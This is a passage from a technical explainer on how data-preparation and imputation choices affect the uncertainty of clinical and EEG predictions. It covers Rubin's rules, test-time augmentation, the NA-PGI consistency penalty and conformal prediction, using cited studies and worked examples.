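$W$ is the average squared standard error within the completed datasets, and $B$ is the variance of the estimates across those datasets. *MISNN* (2023) explains the rule using the law of total variance, which also separates the effects of seeds and datasets. The extra $B/m$ accounts for using only $m$ random draws.

Suppose a hospital estimates how much a treatment lowers the risk of sepsis. Five completed datasets give reductions of 0.07, 0.07, 0.10, 0.13 and 0.13, each with a standard error of 0.020. Then $W = 0.0004$, $B = 0.0009$ and

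$$T = 0.0004 + 1.2 \times 0.0009 = 0.00148$$

The standard error rises from 0.020 to about 0.038, so an analyst who had filled the gaps only once would have reported about half the uncertainty.

Rubin's rule needs some changes to apply to a neural network's prediction. $B$ becomes the variance of the predicted probability between pipelines. A single network gives no standard error for its output, so the variance between seeds or dropout passes has to serve as $W$. The rule also assumes random draws from a distribution of plausible values. Filling a gap with the average or carrying the last value forward draws nothing at random, so the analyst's weights on the pipelines have to replace the distribution. If the team has run every pipeline on its list, it can drop the $1/m$ correction. Like mutual information, $T$ measures only disagreement, so it is zero for a patient whose predicted probability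 is 0.50 under every pipeline and seed.

Mertens, Banzato and de Wreede (2018), in *Construction and assessment of prediction rules for binary outcome*, measured how imputation affects individual predictions. They used logistic regression to predict deaths among 1,053 heart patients, half of whom had missing values, and repeated each analysis ten times. With one imputation per analysis, the middle 80% of deviations from a patient's own average prediction spanned 20.6 percentage points for patients with incomplete records and mid-range risks. The span was 9.9 points even for patients with complete records, because the values filled in for other patients and the random cross-validation splits changed the model.

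Averaging the predictions from 10, 100 and 1,000 imputations reduced the span for incomplete records to 7.4, 2.3 and 0.8 points, respectively, and accuracy barely changed. Averaging made the final prediction repeatable, but the predictions from individual imputations still varied as much as before. A hospital that showed only the average would hide that variation.

Averaging the regression coefficients and then predicting worked less well, leaving a span of 6.5 points even with 1,000 imputations. Mertens and colleagues therefore recommend averaging predictions. Part of the gap is probably due to their design. They drew a new cross-validation split for every imputation when averaging predictions, but used a single split per analysis when averaging coefficients, and more imputations can't average out the effect of one split. The choice is easier for neural networks, because averaging the weights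 of separately trained networks usually doesn't produce a working network.

### Varying the input of a trained network

Test-time augmentation passes altered copies of an image through one trained network, averages the outputs and uses their spread as a measure of uncertainty. It needs no access to the weights, so a hospital can use it with a commercial product. The copies are usually flips, rotations and crops of an already prepared image. To capture variation from preparation choices, they would have to be made from the raw file and differ in steps such as decoding or resizing.

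Results with the usual alterations are mixed. Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2021), in *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, compared methods on detecting breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Ensembles of five networks did best overall, closely followed by passing 50 altered copies of each image through one network. Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Common Uncertainty Estimation Methods with Histopathological Images*, found no systematic gain from this kind of augmentation on similar slides. They scored each method by its accuracy as it rejected a growing share of the uncertain images. On slides from unfamiliar scanners, augmentation raised the average score from 0.940 to 0.961. On slides from new clinics with a familiar scanner, the score fell from 0.938 to 0.931, a difference smaller than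 the variation between training runs.

In *Scene Uncertainty and the Wellington Posterior of Deterministic Image Classifiers*, Tsuei, Golatkar and Soatto (2021) asked what a network would have predicted from other photographs of the same scene. They call the distribution of those predictions the Wellington posterior. They tried to estimate it from one frame of a video, then compared the estimate with the network's predictions for 20 other frames.

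One of Tsuei and colleagues' measures is the share of frames that get a class other than the scene's most common one. This is equivalent to pipeline disagreement, with frames in place of pipelines. Across 889 scenes, the estimated share correlated with the real one at 0.54 for augmentation, 0.54 for deep ensembles and 0.65 for MC Dropout. The best method, a linear approximation of the network with randomly varied weights, reached 0.71. Tsuei and colleagues concluded that no method matched the real variation well and that augmentation was the worst overall. Correlations of this size are still useful to someone who only needs to rank images. They also show that the variation in predictions from changing a network's weights can track the variation from changing its inputs, although the input changes here came from a moving camera rather than from preparation choices.

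Data preparation is easier to study in one respect, because a team that has kept the raw record can run every alternative pipeline on it, whereas a team with a single photograph has to guess the other views of the scene.

Running many copies of each input is slow, so *Learning from Random Subspace Exploration* (2025) trains a single network to reproduce the averaged output. A team could also train a network to reproduce an average over pipelines, but it would need a separate output for how much the pipelines disagree, because the average doesn't show this.

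### Do bad pipelines dilute a good one?

Half of the 128 EEG pipelines scored close to guessing on BCI-IV-2a, so it is reasonable to object to including them in an average. Averaging offers some protection, because if $p$ is the probability given to the true class, the loss $-\log p$ of the average prediction is never larger than the average loss of the pipelines. But it can be larger than the loss of the best pipeline. Suppose a good pipeline gives the true class of a two-class task a probability of 0.90. Averaging it with an uninformative 0.50 gives 0.70, so the prediction is still correct but less confident. Averaging it with a confidently wrong 0.05 gives 0.475, which makes the prediction wrong.

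The most dramatic evidence for the objection comes from *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (Medeiros, 2026). Four kinds of model classified small medical images from three datasets, and averaging predictions over 50 altered copies of each image lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 cases, by up to 31.6 percentage points. But the models had trained only on unaltered images, and at 28 by 28 pixels even a slight rotation changes much of the picture. Predicting from a single altered copy lowered accuracy by up to 43 points, so averaging recovered some of the loss. When Pocevičiūtė and colleagues used the same alterations in training and testing, the average did slightly better than a single prediction. The contrast suggests that much of the harm comes from unfamiliar inputs, which a team can avoid by training a separate network for each pipeline.

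Even when averaging helps overall, some predictions get worse. In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (2020), Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues averaged predictions over 30 versions of each photograph in ImageNet, a standard test of 1,000 classes. A ResNet-18 network's accuracy rose, but just over a third of the labels that changed ended up wrong. But a pipeline that is worse by itself can still improve an average. In *Improved Text Classification via Test-Time Augmentation* (2022), each kind of alteration lowered accuracy when used once, yet averaging four altered samples raised it. This works if the altered versions lead to different mistakes. The bad EEG pipelines may well lead to the same ones, since one step, epoch rejection, changes accuracy by 20.9 points on average.

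One remedy is to learn the weights from labelled examples. In *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026) altered CT scans by, for example, rotating them, adding noise or imitating a lower radiation dose. The table shows the calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) for detecting blood clots in the lungs and bleeding in the skull.

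| Method | Lung clots | Skull bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction, no averaging | 0.239 | 0.051 |
| MC Dropout | 0.240 | 0.050 |
| Deep ensemble of three networks | 0.224 | 0.031 |
| Equal average over altered scans | 0.161 | 0.058 |
| Learned weights, blended with the original prediction | 0.109 | 0.029 |

Equal weights helped on one task and slightly hurt on the other, while learned weights helped on both. Neither method consistently improved the ranking of patients with and without the condition. Learning the weights required about 2,000 labelled scans per task.

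Learned weights are better suited to making the prediction than to reporting its uncertainty. Pipelines that predict well get more weight, so a defensible pipeline that another hospital uses can get almost none, and the reported disagreement would then shrink. A team could use learned weights for the prediction and weights fixed in advance for the disagreement.

Nobody has yet tested the objection on the EEG pipelines. Hou and colleagues report an accuracy of 48.0% for the better half of the pipelines on BCI-IV-2a. This is the average accuracy of 64 separate predictions, not the accuracy of one averaged prediction.

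### Training the network to ignore the pipeline

Hou and colleagues also tried to make the network itself less sensitive, with a method called Normalized Adaptive Pipeline Generator Invariance (NA-PGI). The network trains on recordings prepared with all 128 pipelines. Besides the usual loss for wrong answers, it incurs a penalty when its class scores change between two pipelines that differ in exactly one step. There are 448 such pairs. For a pair $(p, q)$ and a batch of $n$ recordings, the penalty is

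$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert \bar z_i^{(p)} - \bar z_i^{(q)} \big\rVert^2$$

where $\bar z_i^{(p)}$ is the list of class scores for recording $i$ under pipeline $p$, minus their average. Subtracting the average makes sense because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax probabilities. If the centred scores are (1, −1) under one pipeline and (0.5, −0.5) under the other, the penalty for that recording is 0.5. The full penalty is a weighted average over the pairs.

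The method divides the penalty by the variance of the class scores, because the scores differed in size by up to a factor of 50 between datasets. Without this correction, a penalty strength that suited BCI-IV-2a overwhelmed the ordinary loss on SEED-IV. Training treats the variance as a constant, so the network can't reduce the penalty by inflating its scores. The method also multiplies the penalty by the recent flip rate divided by 0.15, within fixed limits, so the penalty doubles at a flip rate of 30% and falls to a tenth of its base strength at 1.5%.

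The second adjustment is meant to prevent collapse. A strong penalty can push training towards a useless network that gives the same answer to every recording, because such a network never flips its answer and so incurs no penalty.

The table compares NA-PGI with ordinary training on one pipeline, ordinary training on all 128 pipelines, and plain consistency training, which also discourages differences but treats all pipelines as equally far apart. Hou and colleagues don't report the accuracy of ordinary training on all 128.

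| Training | BCI-IV-2a: flips | accuracy | PhysionetMI: flips | accuracy | SEED-IV: flips | accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pipeline | 42.4% | 37.6% | 21.7% | 57.7% | 35.8% | 31.9% |
| All pipelines | 42.4% | – | 22.1% | – | 32.3% | – |
| Plain consistency | 41.8% | 38.8% | 17.8% | 57.1% | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| NA-PGI | 40.6% | 30.5% | 18.7% | 56.9% | 23.3% | 33.7% |

In the second row, training on every pipeline made almost no difference to the number of flips on two datasets and only a small difference on the third. If unfamiliar inputs had caused most of the flips, this training should have removed most of them. The result therefore counts against mismatch as the main cause, at least for this network. It doesn't prove that the recordings are ambiguous, since some pipelines may leave too little signal to classify.

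NA-PGI worked best on SEED-IV, where the flip rate fell from 35.8% to 23.3% and accuracy rose slightly. Some of that reduction came from training on all the pipelines, which alone lowered the rate to 32.3%. On PhysionetMI, plain consistency did a little better than NA-PGI. On BCI-IV-2a, NA-PGI lowered the flip rate by 1.8 points but also lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, more than half of the network's 12.6-point advantage over guessing. Hou and colleagues attribute this loss to the dataset having only 22 electrodes, compared with more than 60 in the other two, and recommend plain consistency for recordings with few electrodes.

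All three tests involve weak classifiers. The study used only two classes from PhysionetMI, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the network's 57.7% is only 7.7 points better. The 21.7% flip rate on PhysionetMI therefore comes from a network that hadn't learned the task well. Whether the penalty would help a good classifier is an open question.

The NA-PGI figures in the table also come from a single random seed. Over five seeds, the average flip rate was much lower than in the table, at 13.5% on PhysionetMI and 11.4% on SEED-IV. On SEED-IV, however, it ranged from 5.8% to 23.3%, and the lowest value came from a run in which the network collapsed on at least one of the three splits of the data. Hou and colleagues don't report accuracy for the five seeds, so a low flip rate could mean the classifier is stable or that it gives nearly every recording the same answer.

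On BCI-IV-2a, the entire improvement comes from one collapsed run. The flip rate averaged 41.0% over five seeds, compared with 42.4% for ordinary training. Without the collapsed run, it averaged 43.7%, slightly worse than ordinary training. Anyone who reports a lower flip rate should therefore also report accuracy and how often the network predicts each class.

Even a successful consistency penalty wouldn't make the confidence right. If a network outputs 0.95 for sepsis under one pipeline and 0.05 under another, it could become consistent by outputting 0.95 under both or 0.50 under both. The penalty is the same for both solutions, and only the ordinary loss favours the one that fits the labels. Training for consistency also doesn't answer the model-builder's question, because training on a different list of pipelines might have produced a different, equally consistent network.

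### Fixing one pipeline

The easiest option is to tune the pipeline on validation data, record every setting and software version, and use exactly the same steps in training and deployment. In the EEG study, tuning one step at a time was nearly as good as trying every combination. A fixed pipeline prevents mismatches between training and deployment, keeps software updates from changing a patient's result unnoticed, and is easier to explain. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (2025) recommends a single model over an ensemble when people need very clear and transparent predictions.

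But fixing the pipeline doesn't make the choice less arbitrary. The sepsis patient still gets 0.95 or 0.05 depending on which pipeline the team chose, and the hospital never sees the other number. Tuning gives a good reason for the choice only if one pipeline is clearly better. On SEED-IV, average accuracy hardly differed between pipelines, so the most accurate one may have ranked first by chance.

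Zhan, Yu and Jia (2026) make a similar argument about science in *AI for Science Should Treat Measurement-to-Dataset Pipelines as Inference Components*. They argue that standard toolchains make procedures uniform but do not show that conclusions would hold under another acceptable procedure. They propose keeping the toolchains but publishing a machine-readable list of the acceptable alternatives with each dataset, so that others can rerun the analysis within a stated computing budget.

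They support this with EEG recordings of people with and without depression. They combined 864 preprocessing pipelines with 284 ways of measuring the connection between two electrodes, and tested whether left–right symmetry differed between the groups. Of the 245,376 combinations, only one gave a significant result in two separate datasets with the same direction and ordering. This is weaker evidence about pipelines than it looks, because if depression has little effect on this symmetry, almost every combination should fail however the data are prepared. The count also mixes preparation choices with choices of connection measure, and it concerns group differences, not individual predictions.

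### What a conformal set guarantees

Some teams with a fixed pipeline add conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of labels. The usual version needs a calibration set of labelled patients whom the network hasn't trained on. For each of them, the team calculates one minus the probability that the network gave the true class. If 90% of these scores are at most 0.80 (after a small correction for the sample size), the set for a new patient contains every class with a probability of at least 0.20. With a target error rate $\alpha$ of 10%, the guarantee is

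$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $Y$ is the true label and $C(X)$ is the set. It holds for any network, good or bad, as long as the calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A hospital that changes its pipeline after calibration breaks this condition.

The guarantee gives no reason to prefer one pipeline over another. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) proved in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* that it holds after almost any imputation method that treats all records alike, regardless of why values are missing. Suppose the cut-off is 0.20 under both ways of filling in lactate. The patient with a predicted probability of sepsis of 0.95 under one and 0.05 under the other gets the set {sepsis} from the first pipeline and {no sepsis} from the second. Both pipelines can still be right for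 90% of patients, because the guarantee applies to the average over patients rather than to each patient.

A coverage guarantee limits how often two pipelines can produce prediction sets with no label in common. When that happens, at least one set must omit the true label. If each pipeline's sets omit it for at most 10% of patients, this can happen for at most 20% of them. Raising coverage to 99% lowers the limit to 2%, but makes the sets larger and so less informative.

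A team can combine conformal prediction with averaging by first averaging over both pipelines and then calibrating the result. The patient's probabilities are then 0.50 and 0.50, and with the same cut-off the set contains both labels, which shows that the answer is in doubt. The guarantee still holds. Averaging also need not make the sets larger overall. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) averages over altered copies of images before calibrating, and reports smaller sets than conformal prediction without the copies.

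Zaffran and colleagues found that standard conformal methods can fall far short of the target coverage rate for patients whose most predictive measurement is missing, even though the average over all patients is correct. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) also treats coverage for each pattern of missing values as a separate goal. Zaffran and colleagues propose hiding the measurements a patient lacks in the calibration records too, so that the cut-off comes from comparable cases. Their proof assumes that values go missing completely at random. That is plausible when a device fails, but less so for lactate, which doctors tend to measure when they already suspect that a patient is seriously ill.
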